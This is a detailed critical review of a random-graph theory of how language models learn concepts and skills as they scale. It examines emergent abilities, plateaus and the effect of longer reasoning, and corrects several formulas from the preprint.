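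These data do match the concept theory in one qualitative respect, because parameters and text each help more when there is more of the other. Videau and colleagues found this for Farseer by estimating directly from the measured losses how the benefit of extra parameters changes with the amount of text. The finding fits Xu and colleagues' results for scarce text. The original Chinchilla formula, which has separate terms for parameters and text, had an average error of 2.34% on the same 112 runs. In the concept theory, room and text are useful only together, but extra parameters can also undo learning, whereas in the fitted formula they always reduce the loss at least a little.

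Ellis-Mohr and colleagues noticed a sharp drop in their plots where models are too large for their text. They attribute it to the finite-size formula, which they say doesn't apply to such models, and leave this range out of their study. The formula does become inaccurate there. At 16 tokens per parameter, it gives about 21% of concepts learned instead of 11%. But the threshold equation doesn't use that approximation and shows the same drop, so the cause must be the peeling rule and the assumption of six equally common concepts per text.

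A smaller number of concepts per text would remove the cliff. If a model has 20% fewer texts per concept than is best for its budget, it learns about 3% fewer concepts than the best model when texts average one concept each, and about 10% fewer when they average two. Those curves are closer to the flat ones in real data. But below 2.718 concepts per text, the sudden jump in learning, which was the April 2024 paper's main result, also disappears.

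### The proof that parameters and data grow equally

Nayak and Varshney's main theoretical result is that, as the budget increases, the best R and T grow in the same proportion, and therefore so do the best model size and amount of data. Their proof rules out the two extremes.

At one extreme, the amount of text becomes ever smaller relative to the room for concepts, so T/R shrinks towards zero. The paper uses a bound from coding theory to show that the share of concepts learned then shrinks to zero too. A simpler argument also shows that this can't be the best split. In peeling, each text teaches at most one concept, because after that it has no unknown concepts left. A model therefore can't learn more than T concepts, however much room it has.

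At the other extreme, T/R grows without limit, and the model learns nearly everything it has room for but wastes much of its text. With 100 texts per concept, for example, making the model 10% larger and dividing the amount of text by 1.1 leaves 83 texts per concept. That is still far more than enough, so the model learns 10% more concepts. This split is not the best one, because it can always be improved in this way.

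Nayak and Varshney conclude from this that the best T/R must approach a constant. Their argument doesn't prove this, because a ratio can avoid both extremes without converging. For example, it could keep moving between 5 and 10 as budgets grow.

The gap can be closed within their model. Let r stand for T/R and s(r) for the share of learnable concepts that the model learns. In large graphs, this share depends only on r. Write K for the fixed product R × T. Then R = √(K/r), and

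number learned = √K × s(r) / √r.

The budget affects only the factor √K, so the same value of r maximizes s(r)/√r for every large budget. R and T therefore both grow as the square root of the compute.

This derivation doesn't use the peeling rule. Any learning rule leads to equal growth if the share learned depends only on the number of texts per concept and a best ratio exists. Most of the result therefore comes from the assumptions that every concept takes the same number of parameters, every text has the same number of tokens, and the average number of concepts per text doesn't change with model size.

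The last of these is easy to doubt, since a larger model might find more to learn in the same text. If a model ten times larger found seven concepts per text instead of six, its threshold would be 8.9 texts per concept instead of 4.5. It would then need about twice as many tokens per parameter, so tokens and parameters would no longer grow in equal proportion.

The equal growth of data and parameters also depends on concepts being equally frequent. In the quantization model, some quanta are much rarer than others, so data has to grow faster than parameters. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), a paper on AI models for chemistry, uses a version of the peeling model in which concept frequencies follow Zipf's law. If the frequency of a concept is inversely proportional to its rank, the rarest of 350,000 concepts receives one link in 4.7 million, and the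 rarest of 3.5 million receives one in 55 million. With ten times as many concepts, a model would need almost 12 times as many texts for its rarest concept to appear equally often. Measurements could easily miss such a small departure from equal growth.

Nayak and Varshney suggest that their proof may mean there is nothing left to gain from better scaling of data and compute. The proof shows at most that no other split does better if their assumptions hold. They also point out that changing how concepts are distributed over texts could bring improvement. They think this distribution depends partly on the model's architecture, so a better architecture might learn more concepts from the same text.

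### A lower bound on the excess entropy

The theory also connects unlearned concepts to the loss. The unlearned concepts form a stopping set, so the texts that still cause trouble are those with at least two of them. If a share q of the learnable concepts is unlearned, the share of such texts is

P = 1 − e^(−cq) × (1 + cq),

which is about (cq)²/2 when cq is small. (Nayak and Varshney's printed approximation has a larger constant in front of the square.) Like Arora and Goyal, they assume that the model answers the cloze questions about these texts incorrectly.

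They then rearrange Arora and Goyal's bound on errors, √(2 × excess entropy), to show that a model with error rate P must have an excess entropy of at least P²/2. With six concepts per text, a model that has learned all but 10% of its learnable concepts makes errors on 12% of texts, so its excess entropy is at least 0.007. If it has learned all but 1%, the lower bound is below 0.000002.

The finite-size formula predicts that a model of Chinchilla's size, near the best split, leaves only about one in a thousand learnable concepts unlearned. The lower bound on the model's excess entropy is then far less than one millionth, while the corrected estimate from real losses is 0.16. When parameters and data both grow tenfold, the lower bound falls at least a hundredfold, but the measured excess only about halves.

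Nayak and Varshney interpret the gap between the lower bound and the true value as room for a tighter bound, better architectures, or both. But the bound also leaves out every unlearnable concept. A model without room for a concept should predict texts about it badly, but the graph has no links to such concepts, so they never count as errors. With unlimited text, the bound would be practically zero for a model of any size. But in the corrected Chinchilla fit, limited model size alone accounts for about half of Chinchilla's excess entropy, and more text would not remove that half.

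This is a strange omission in a theory built around limited room. The quantization model handles it more naturally, because in that model missing quanta raise the loss. Doing the same here would require specifying how often texts involve the unlearnable concepts, and therefore which concepts a model leaves out.

### Recent measurements of the best ratio

The proof of equal growth depends heavily on its assumptions, so it matters whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. It roughly does for the original Chinchilla models. The best number of tokens per parameter falls by 0.6 to 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute in the refits by Schaeffer and colleagues, depending on how one counts parameters, but the uncertainty is too large to establish a trend.

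They also tested which mistakes in the parameter counts could have produced a false result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the best ratio but leaves it constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model makes the ratio change with the budget, because it affects small models most. Changes of up to about 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model, moved the fitted exponent for parameters from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers could cause such an error. The concept theory is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't specify which parameters provide room for concepts.

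*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a different best ratio, about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, for models trained on two large collections of web text. The ratio showed no clear trend with compute and was similar for several methods of selecting the text. Nayak and Varshney's theory matches this ratio if the number of concepts per text is about five instead of six, but it could match almost any other constant ratio too.

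Equal growth also follows from formulas that involve no concepts at all. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) assumes that the loss contains one term for data and one for parameters, c_D/D^(1/3) and c_N/N^(1/3). Because the exponents are equal, the best split for every budget is

D/N = (c_D/c_N)³.

The paper finds that this agrees well with both the Chinchilla and the Farseer data. Because the coefficients are cubed, a 10% larger c_D raises the best number of tokens per parameter by a third. On this account, differences between 10 and 20 tokens per parameter need no deep explanation, and a constant ratio doesn't distinguish the concept theory from a pair of smooth power laws.

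Videau and colleagues dispute that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is constant. Using the Farseer losses directly, without assuming a formula, they estimate that the ratio scales as compute to the power −0.14 or −0.15, so it falls by nearly 30% for every tenfold increase in compute. For a second set of runs, which they trained themselves, their formula implies that the ratio rises by nearly 20% instead. They conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture. If they are right, equal growth of parameters and tokens is only a good approximation over a limited range, and a theory that derives it exactly for every kind of text is too general.

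Developers train some small models at much higher ratios than these. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. With Nayak and Varshney's constants, it can hold 40,000 concepts and would have learned practically all of them after the first 1% of its training text, leaving almost nothing to learn from the rest.

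## October 2024: from concepts to skills, sudden gains and plateaus

In the lower half of Nayak and Varshney's model, a language model learns concepts by peeling. The upper half builds skills out of these concepts and estimates how often a language model can combine the skills that a task requires. The upper half also needs its own source of sudden gains, because a compute-optimal language model has about the same number of texts per concept at every size and so never crosses the peeling threshold as it grows.

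### Levels, prerequisites and links

Nayak and Varshney arrange skills in levels. Each skill has a random set of concepts, and skills above the first level also have prerequisites one level down. A model acquires a skill once it has acquired all of its prerequisites and learned at least one of its concepts. For example, compound interest might have percentages and powers as prerequisites, and its concepts might include loans, deposits and annual rates.

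Requiring only one concept per skill is a very weak condition, since a model with the right prerequisites could acquire compound interest just by learning what a loan is. The paper's plots use 1,000 skills per level, and each concept belongs to one skill per level on average. A model of Chinchilla's size has room for 350,000 concepts, or about 350 per skill. It will almost always have learned at least one concept for any given skill, so in practice only the prerequisites determine whether it acquires that skill.

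The theory links two skills on the same level if enough different pairs of concepts, one from each skill, occur together in training texts. For example, a text about foreign mortgages that mentions both loans and exchange rates provides one pair for the skills of compound interest and currency conversion. A thousand texts with the same two concepts still count as one pair. In the paper's example with 100 levels, the required number of pairs is e^(0.07 × level), which is about 2 at level 10, 33 at level 50 and 1,100 at level 100. Skills at higher levels also have more prerequisites, with between five and six at level 50.

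The average number of links per skill is then at least

d = n × P(X ≥ h) × b^(2σ),

where n is the number of skills in the level, X the number of pairs that two skills share, h the required number and σ the number of prerequisites per skill. The letter b stands for the share of skills in the level below that belong to its giant component, and the last factor is the probability that all the prerequisites of both skills do. If b is 90%, this factor is only 30% at level 50, so a level can hardly connect until the one below it is nearly complete.

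### Combining skills that never occurred together

The theory assumes that a model can combine two skills whenever a path of links connects them, even if no training text contained both. This is plausible when every link in the path deals with the same kind of thing. For example, a model that has read about interest on foreign loans and about travel budgets in foreign currencies can probably work out the interest on a loan for a holiday abroad, because every step deals with sums of money.

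The assumption fails when a network can't carry out the combined calculation. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Every example contained the necessary parts together: adding two digits, carrying, and moving to the next position. Single-layer models were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but never managed the longer sums, however wide the researchers made the models. Models with more layers sometimes did. All the models saw the same parts together in training, so the training data can't explain the difference.

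Paths in a sparse graph are also long. In a level of 1,000 skills with two links each, two connected skills are typically about ten links apart. In the theory, they are no harder to combine than direct neighbours. But in *OMEGA*, models trained on mathematical skills separately almost always failed problems that needed two skills at once, which suggests that even a single new combination can be difficult.

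### From links to accuracy

Let g be the share of a level's skills in its giant component. With d links per skill on average, g follows the same equation as in the simplest random graph:

g = 1 − e^(−dg).

If a task needs m random skills from the level, all lie in the giant component with probability g^m. A model might also succeed because the skills share a smaller component, so g^m is a lower bound on its accuracy.

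| Links per skill (d) | Share in the giant component (g) | Accuracy, 2 skills | Accuracy, 5 skills | Accuracy, 7 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% | 7% | 2% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 32% | 20% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 74% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

For a task with five skills, the bound rises from zero to 74% as the average number of links goes from one to three. This would not be very sudden if links accumulated slowly, but they don't. In the paper's formula, two skills share on average about

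c²T / (2n²)

pairs, where c is the number of concepts per text and T the number of texts. At level 50 they need 34 pairs (the first whole number above 33.1). When the average is about 19, only one pair of skills in a thousand gets that many, which gives each of the 1,000 skills one link. When the average is about 20, three in a thousand do. An increase of 7% in the amount of text is therefore enough to raise the average number of links from one to three. With the published constants and five texts per concept, this happens between about 42 and 45 billion parameters.

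Unless the model is very small, the average number of shared pairs doesn't depend on the number of parameters. In a larger model each skill has more concepts, but any two concepts occur together less often, and the two effects cancel. Size matters in the paper's plots only because larger compute-optimal models are trained on more text.

This makes one of the original examples of emergence hard to explain. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, equivalent to 375,000 texts of 800,000 tokens each. By the formula, two skills then share nearly seven pairs on average in both the 6.7-billion-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter model. But GPT-3's arithmetic score rose clearly above chance between these two sizes. The theory predicts jumps when models and their data grow together, but it does not explain this one.

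### Jumps, smooth rises and plateaus

Most tests contain questions of varying difficulty, so Nayak and Varshney let a test draw on skills from many levels. The test's accuracy is the average of the curves for each level, weighted by the number of questions at that level. In their example, a question needs two to seven skills, all from the same level.

They compare two ways of spreading questions over the 100 levels. In the first, the levels follow a binomial distribution centered on level 50, so nearly all questions fall between levels 40 and 60. In the second, two-fifths of the questions lie around level 20, two-fifths around level 60 and one-fifth around level 95.

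Lower levels connect first and each connects quickly, so accuracy at any moment is roughly the share of questions at or below the highest connected level. The table uses this approximation. Its model sizes are those at which each level's giant component appears, calculated from the paper's constants with five texts per concept.

| Highest connected level | Parameters (billions) | All questions at level 50 | One broad spread | Three clusters |
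|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 30 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 40 | 16 | 0% | 3% | 40% |
| 50 | 42 | 100% | 54% | 41% |
| 60 | 99 | 100% | 98% | 62% |
| 70 | 230 | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| 80 | 500 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 90 | 1,100 | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| 100 | 2,200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If all the questions are at a single level, accuracy jumps as the model grows. If they are spread broadly across levels, accuracy rises smoothly over about a sixfold increase in model size. If they fall into three clusters, accuracy stays at about 40% from 5 to 42 billion parameters, and at about 80% from 230 billion to just over a trillion.

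These sizes follow from constants that the authors chose for illustration, so they aren't forecasts. The shapes are hardly predictions either, because each curve adds up the assumed distribution of questions, starting from the lowest level. A suitable distribution can reproduce any rising curve, so a measured plateau supports the theory only if there is independent evidence that the questions fall into clusters.

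### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that sudden gains mostly come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a completely correct answer counts. If errors are independent, accuracy is p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 50% to 80% to 95% raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%. Steady improvement in p can therefore look like a sudden gain in accuracy.

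They tested this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The models showed a jump in accuracy when scored on exact answers of four or five digits. The improvement was gradual when they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one has to change, add or remove to get the right answer. They also generated more test questions, because a hundred are too few to distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. With more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

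On BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an answer that exactly matches the reference, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The jumps shown by Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the tasks were rescored with a measure that takes the models' probabilities into account.

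The formula p^L has the same form as the theory's bound g^m, so part of the sudden rise in the concept theory also comes from requiring everything to be right at once. But Schaeffer and colleagues assume that p improves steadily at every size, whereas g is exactly zero until the average number of links reaches one. If all the questions are at one level, giving partial credit should not remove the threshold. GPT-3's gradual improvement under edit distance counts against that version of the theory. A version with questions spread over many levels can still fit this result, because it can produce almost any rising curve.

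Nayak and Varshney returned to the dispute in their 2025 paper with Ellis-Mohr. They acknowledge that the origin of the jumps is debated, and cite a growing body of theoretical work that explains them by the structure of what models learn. They also cite the quantization model and evidence that networks contain discrete features. This theory and evidence make real jumps plausible, but don't address the objection that particular published jumps were produced by the scoring.

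Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, arguing that a smooth score can improve without any gain in the ability a test is meant to measure. One such score is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options per question, and the correct answer is equally often in each position. A model that always gives the first option 100% probability gets an average score of 1.5, while a model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is much better, but neither model has learned anything about which option is right.

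Du and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. They define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, a definition quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). They found that some abilities appear only below a certain loss, even with continuous scores. Defining emergence by loss fits the concept theory's formula better than defining it by size, because a small model can reach the same loss as a larger one by training on more text.

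### Results from 2025 and 2026

The disagreement has continued. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that the jumps disappear, and lists tasks on which it still sees discontinuities, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) says apparent emergence largely disappears under smooth scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump remains when the scoring, the prompt or the subset of questions changes, and then looking for a mechanism inside the model.

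The best evidence for predictable gains comes from a team at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and measured accuracy on twelve common tests. With Q for accuracy, adjusted so that chance counts as zero, and C for training compute, they fitted

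−log Q = A / C^α.

Each time the left-hand side halves, accuracy rises to its square root, for example from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. A smooth law can therefore produce a fairly steep rise in ordinary accuracy. The team fitted the law to smaller training runs and used it to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was two percentage points, but it was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

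But these fits used only runs at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The law describes how accuracy grows once a model can do some of a task. It was not tested on the more disputed question of when a model first becomes able to do so.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found much less regularity. For 46 tasks from an earlier study, they plotted performance against the models' loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. Others showed sudden breakthroughs, no trend, a lot of noise, or a decline as the loss improved. The result also depended on the experimental set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one set of experiments and improved cleanly in another.

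The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Lourie and colleagues count S-shaped curves as breakthroughs and the Apple formula can fit such curves. The declines are harder for the concept theory to explain than the jumps. In that theory, every level can only become better connected as long as a model and its text grow together, so accuracy should never fall.

### When identical models learn different things

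Most of this debate relies on one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues repeated runs with different random starting points, and their results challenge both sides. In the addition experiment, they trained 200 models at each size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. A researcher with one run per size would see a jump if the run at the next size happened to be in the successful group, but might see a smooth rise with different random starting points.

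The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact answers with a continuous score based on the model's loss, so the split wasn't caused by the scoring. They found a similar split with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Training large models from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they reset the last part of the network to random values and trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, only some of the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer in the required format, while all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did.

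In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues at New York University looked for what changes inside a model at such a moment. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability a model gave to the correct next number stayed very low for much of the training, then rose sharply between two saved versions. Because the jump is in the probability itself, no scoring rule can have caused it. The jump came at a different time in each run and, on average, earlier in larger models. Some of the small models never made the jump.

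The jump coincided with changes in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses. Two kinds of head had to work together, one that attends to the previous token and one that finds what to copy. When the attention patterns from just after the jump were inserted into the model saved just before it, that model showed most of the improvement.

An ability that needs several parts at once resembles a skill with prerequisites, which is good support for that part of the concept theory. But the theory also implies that two models of the same size trained on the same text should acquire the same abilities, because the text determines the links between skills and large random graphs behave almost identically every time. In these experiments, such models often acquired different abilities.

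### Whether a plateau announces another rise

Nayak and Varshney argue optimistically from their curves that a plateau indicates one or more further jumps may follow with more scaling. In the example with three clusters, this is true by construction, because a fifth of the questions were placed around level 95.

The first part of such a curve doesn't show whether a third cluster exists. Suppose another test has only the first two clusters, and a fifth of its questions have wrong answer keys. Its curve would look the same up to a trillion parameters and then stay at 80% forever. Several popular tests do contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, as Krajewski and colleagues point out.

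The claim includes neither a date nor a model size, so no plateau, however long, can refute it. To make it testable, someone would have to estimate the theory's constants from other tests and assign the questions to levels before testing larger models, for instance by counting each question's prerequisites. The theory would then predict the model size at which the next cluster should become solvable, and it would be wrong if models trained on enough text grew well past that size without improving.

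Two other tests of the theory don't require a forecast. First, models of different sizes on a plateau should solve the same questions, because the lower levels are fully connected and the next ones are not connected at all. If larger models solve new questions but fail others that smaller ones solved, the plateau has a different cause. Second, the loss on the correct answers to the unsolved questions shouldn't fall steadily across the plateau, because an all-or-nothing theory doesn't allow partial progress. Wei and colleagues found such a fall for some tasks with flat accuracy.

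Even a later rise in accuracy would confirm the prediction only if it came from more parameters and text. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues argue that longer reasoning can also raise accuracy that has plateaued, without changing the model's size.

### What became of the plateau of 2024

People were also publicly debating the plateau when Nayak and Varshney wrote their paper. In 2025, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cited many people in the field who thought that simply enlarging models now brought diminishing gains, partly because good text was running out.

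The plateau turned out to be wrong as a forecast about AI progress in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that most had expected too little, including those of AI researchers and forecasters with strong track records. Even a very fast scenario, in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, was not far off. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked this scenario, which was their own, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they put measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%.

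Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that Stanford's long-running study of AI concluded in November 2026 that scaling is hitting limits. In the same month, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He looked at the length of task that models complete with 80% success, measured by the time a person would need. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure was growing, but more slowly than the forecasts implied.

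None of this shows whether the gains from size alone had reached a plateau. Todd attributes the progress to four things that all kept working: pre-training, reinforcement learning, using more computation when models answer, and software that lets them act as agents. The concept theory covers only the first, so the progress since 2024 can't count as the further rise it predicted.

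## July 2025: a revised rule for acquiring skills, and the effect of longer reasoning

Nayak and Varshney's 2024 theory covers what a model acquires in training but not how it answers questions afterwards. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps often lead to better answers. In July 2025, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney extended the theory to answering questions, which they treat as a search through the skills a model has acquired. They also replaced the rule for acquiring and linking skills, because the old one gave wrong predictions about the balance between parameters and text. A Royal Society journal published the paper in February 2026, but the formulas here are from the preprint.

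### Why the old rule had to go

Under the 2024 rule, two skills are linked if enough pairs of their concepts occur together in the texts. Whether they are linked therefore depends on the amount of text but hardly on the size of the model. With a fixed training budget, a smaller model can train on more text, so under this rule its skills are better connected.

With the 2024 constants, a model like Chinchilla connects its skills up to about level 55 of 100. A model half as large, trained on twice as much text with the same compute, would get to about level 64. The smaller model should therefore do better on difficult tasks, but the corrected Chinchilla fit gives it a slightly higher loss. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe the same problem. The old rule sometimes predicted higher accuracy as a model moved away from the compute-optimal ratio, although performance should get worse.

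Under the new rule, it no longer matters which concepts occur together. A model acquires a skill once it has learned at least a set number of the skill's concepts, and advanced skills have fewer concepts than basic ones. In the paper's main example, with 10,000 skills per level, the average number of concepts per skill is

μ = (R / 10,000) × e^(−level/10).

The example uses an estimated training budget of 3.35 × 10^25 operations for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At 20 tokens per parameter, this budget is enough to train a model with about 530 billion parameters. The paper assumes 2,500 parameters per concept, so the model could represent 211 million concepts.

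| Level | Average concepts per skill | Minimum for every skill in the level, with 99% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,800 | 7,300 |
| 30 | 1,050 | 880 |
| 50 | 142 | 80 |
| 60 | 52 | 14 |
| 70 | 19 | no guarantee |

When a skill involves fewer concepts, a model can miss fewer of them and still acquire the skill. If each skill requires 15 learned concepts, a model that has learned half of all concepts will usually acquire a skill at level 60 but rarely one at level 70.

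The new rule ties skills directly to the number of learned concepts, which already peaked near the compute-optimal ratio in the 2024 theory. This removes the wrong prediction, but the resulting agreement follows from how the rule is defined. The rule also covers only one side of the peak, because Ellis-Mohr and colleagues leave out models that are too large for the amount of text they are trained on. They admit that their formula for learned concepts fails for those models.

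### Mistakes in the formulas

Several of the preprint's formulas need correcting before anyone can use them. The preprint gives

2ν* × Q(√(2R) × (ε* − 1/2) / α)

as the probability that a model learns a concept. In Nayak and Varshney's 2024 paper, exactly this expression is the probability that the model does not learn it. With plenty of text, the expression is close to zero, so on the 2025 reading more text would make a model learn less. The correct probability is one minus this expression.

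The last column of the table comes from a bound that the preprint describes as an upper limit on the number of concepts per skill. With S for the number of skills in a level and ρ for the accepted risk of error, it is

μ × (1 − √(2 ln(S/ρ) / μ)).

The minus sign makes this a lower bound, which is what is needed to show that a skill has enough concepts. With ρ = 1%, the bound is negative from level 67 upwards, so it gives no guarantee at those levels.

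A third formula gives the minimum probability that a model acquires a skill. Two of its three cases are valid bounds. The other case sets the probability to 1 when the skill has no more concepts than the rule requires the model to learn. For example, if a skill has eight concepts and the rule requires ten, the formula gives a probability of 1, even though the model cannot acquire the skill. The mistake affects advanced skills most, because they have the fewest concepts.

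These three look like slips in the write-up and are easy to fix. The treatment of links between skills is a more serious problem. Two skills on a level now count as linked if the model has acquired both, along with their prerequisites. Suppose it has acquired 3% of the 10,000 skills on a level. Those 300 skills are all linked to one another and the other 9,700 have no links, so the largest connected group contains 3% of the level. But Ellis-Mohr and colleagues treat the links as independent, each with a probability of 0.03², or 0.0009. That gives an average of nine links per skill, and under the giant-component equation the largest group then contains more than 99.9% of the level.

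### Reasoning as a walk over skills

The new part of the theory is called directed stochastic skill search. To complete a task, a model has to apply m skills in the right order. At each step it chooses a skill, and if this is the one it needs next, it tries to apply it. If the attempt succeeds, the model moves on to the next skill. If the choice is wrong or the attempt fails, it uses up the step but keeps its progress.

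The probability of choosing the right skill depends on how many other skills look relevant and on how well the model directs its search. In the paper's main example, a task needs five skills and 30 look relevant. Half of the time the model picks the right skill directly, and otherwise it picks one of the 30 at random, so it chooses correctly 52% of the time.

Let u be the probability that a step succeeds, including both the choice and the attempt. The model completes the task within n steps if at least m of them succeed, and the probability of this is

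Σ C(n, j) × u^j × (1 − u)^(n−j), summed over j from m to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j steps out of n. For a task with five skills and u = 50%, the results are:

| Steps allowed | Probability of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 15 | 94% |
| 20 | 99.4% |

The model succeeds more often in the last row than in the first because it has time to recover from failures, not because it is better at any single step.

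This relies heavily on assuming that a failed step does no harm. If a single mistake ruined the task, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete twenty steps only 36% of the time. In the walk, five spare steps would raise this to 99.9%, but only because the model is assumed to notice and correct its mistakes. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues know that their assumption of perfect memory favours long chains of reasoning, and they give an extreme counterexample in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows. In that case, the best strategy is to use all the steps for separate attempts.

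A model can also explore several continuations at each step and keep the best one. The paper compares this branching with a single chain that uses the same amount of computation, assuming that a perfect judge picks the continuation. If each step rarely succeeds, branching multiplies the probability of success by about b^(m/2), where b is the number of branches and m is the number of skills. With four branches and five skills, that factor is 32. If nearly every step succeeds, the single chain is better because the extra branches waste computation.

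Separate attempts help only if there is a good way to choose between the answers. For example, a model might face two equally common yes-or-no problems and get one right 80% of the time and the other 30%. With a single attempt, its average accuracy is 55%. Eleven attempts raise this to 99% with a perfect checker but lower it to 53% with a majority vote, because the vote makes the model wrong more often on the harder problem.

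### Replacing a hard skill with simpler ones

The revised theory also allows a model to avoid a skill it lacks. Someone who doesn't know 6 × 47 by heart can work out 6 × 40 and 6 × 7 and add the results. In the theory, one skill can be replaced by several from the level below, and the number is half the natural logarithm of the skill's level. Around level 65 this is about two, so each step down the hierarchy roughly doubles the work:

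| Level of the skills used | Skills needed |
|---|---|
| 65 | 5 |
| 64 | 11 |
| 63 | 22 |
| 62 | 45 |
| 57 | about 1,600 |
| 56 | about 3,300 |

The paper assumes 25 tokens per step, so a budget of 64,000 tokens allows 2,560 steps. Even if every step succeeded, the model could go down at most eight levels. Replacement also works upwards, since a model with more advanced skills can complete a task in fewer steps. The theory assumes that the model uses whichever single level gives it the best chance of success, although Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that real strategies could mix levels.

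The formula fails near the bottom of the hierarchy. Below level 8, half the logarithm is less than one, so going down a level makes a task shorter. By this rule, a model could replace five skills at level 7 with a single skill at level 1.

A model also has to recognise which simpler skills to use and in what order, and this can be the difficult part. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) studied models that had to learn a combined task from examples in the prompt. Their success depended heavily on recognising that the task was a combination and on matching each basic skill to the right step. The paper also proves that a learner could do this in principle, so a model may fail even when it has the basic skills. In the walk, the closest equivalent is the probability of choosing the right skill, but the theory takes this probability as given and does not explain how a model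 finds a decomposition it has not been shown.

### Why longer reasoning can make size matter more

Theorem 2 of the paper explains how longer reasoning can end a plateau. If a model applies a skill successfully with probability r at each step, its probability of succeeding at least once in t steps is

1 − (1 − r)^t.

A larger model has a slightly higher r. Differentiating this expression shows that a small increase in r raises the overall probability of success by t × (1 − r)^(t−1) times the increase in r.

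For r = 10%, this factor is largest with nine or ten steps, at 9 × 0.9^8, or 3.87. If a somewhat larger model has r = 11%, its success rate is one percentage point higher with a single step and 3.7 points higher with nine steps (65.0% compared with 61.3%). With 50 steps, the factor is below 0.3, because the smaller model already succeeds more than 99% of the time.

The effect is larger for harder skills. The factor reaches 37 at r = 1%, but extra steps never increase the sensitivity to size when r is 50% or more.

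Models may therefore be improving as they grow even when their accuracy looks flat. Suppose r rises from 0.1% in a small model to 1% in a large one. On a test that allows one step, both models would almost always fail, and the ability would seem to need a much larger model. With 100 steps, the small model would succeed 10% of the time and the large one 63%. The size at which an ability emerges thus depends on how much reasoning the test allows.

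The theorem assumes that attempts are independent and that the model recognises a success, and the benefit of extra attempts depends on both. A model with an average success rate of 10% may have a 10% chance on every problem, or it may always solve one problem in ten and never solve the others. With nine attempts at each problem, its accuracy rises to 61% in the first case but stays at 10% in the second.

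Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest, without proof, two further ways reasoning can help. A task that needs twenty skills is impossible in ten steps, so a larger model may show no improvement until it has more steps. Reasoning can also break a difficult step into easier ones. They conclude that scores should improve smoothly with longer reasoning on tests with a broad range of difficulty, but may jump on tests whose questions cluster around certain levels of difficulty.

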